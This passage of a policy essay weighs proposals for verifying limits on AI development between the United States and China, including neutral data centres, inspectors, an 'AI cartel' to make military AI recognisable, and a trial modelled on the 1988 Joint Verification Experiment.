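Vaynman and Volpe doubt that inspections like these could work for AI, because they think the harm from revealing so many secrets would outweigh the benefits of restraint. For the same reason, they reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

The neutral data centre partly addresses this objection, because the checks would not require people to read the secrets. Harack and colleagues also designed their proposals for difficult conditions, assuming that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms will improve quickly and that an agreement may have to cover even secret military uses. They do not claim that governments could verify limits on data centres today, so they disagree with Vaynman and Volpe mainly about what engineering can achieve in the next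 few years. I would give their detailed designs more weight than a general claim that the problem can't be solved, but military commanders won't hand over a military model on the basis of a design that exists only on paper.

Time may be the bigger difficulty. A full system that took five years from the Oxford study's publication in July 2025 would be ready in mid-2030. Miles Brundage, one of the study's authors, forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer tasks by 2027. If he is right, the full system could arrive too late to slow the most important part of the race. The two countries could start sooner with satellites and human inspectors, then add the separate recording devices at the largest data centres. Inspectors are less reliable and raise their own security problems, but governments could organise them fairly quickly.

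Vaynman and Volpe would begin instead with their plan to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce it. They think companies might accept this for commercial reasons, as American chemical manufacturers accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. The cartel would not slow AI development, but if it made military AI easier to recognise, governments might later be able to limit the most dangerous kinds without inspecting everything else.

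Harack and colleagues say that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. Better inspections won't persuade a government to slow down if it would rather win, but they could remove a sincere fear that the other side will cheat, and they would make it harder to use that fear as an excuse.

The two governments could start to find out which checks are possible before they agree to any limits. Brundage and Werner suggest the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured the size of underground explosions. Their governments had signed a treaty limiting such tests in 1974 but ratified it only in 1990, after agreeing on better ways to check compliance. The United States and China could use the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September to arrange a similar trial at one civilian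 data centre in each country, and neither would have to slow down to take part.
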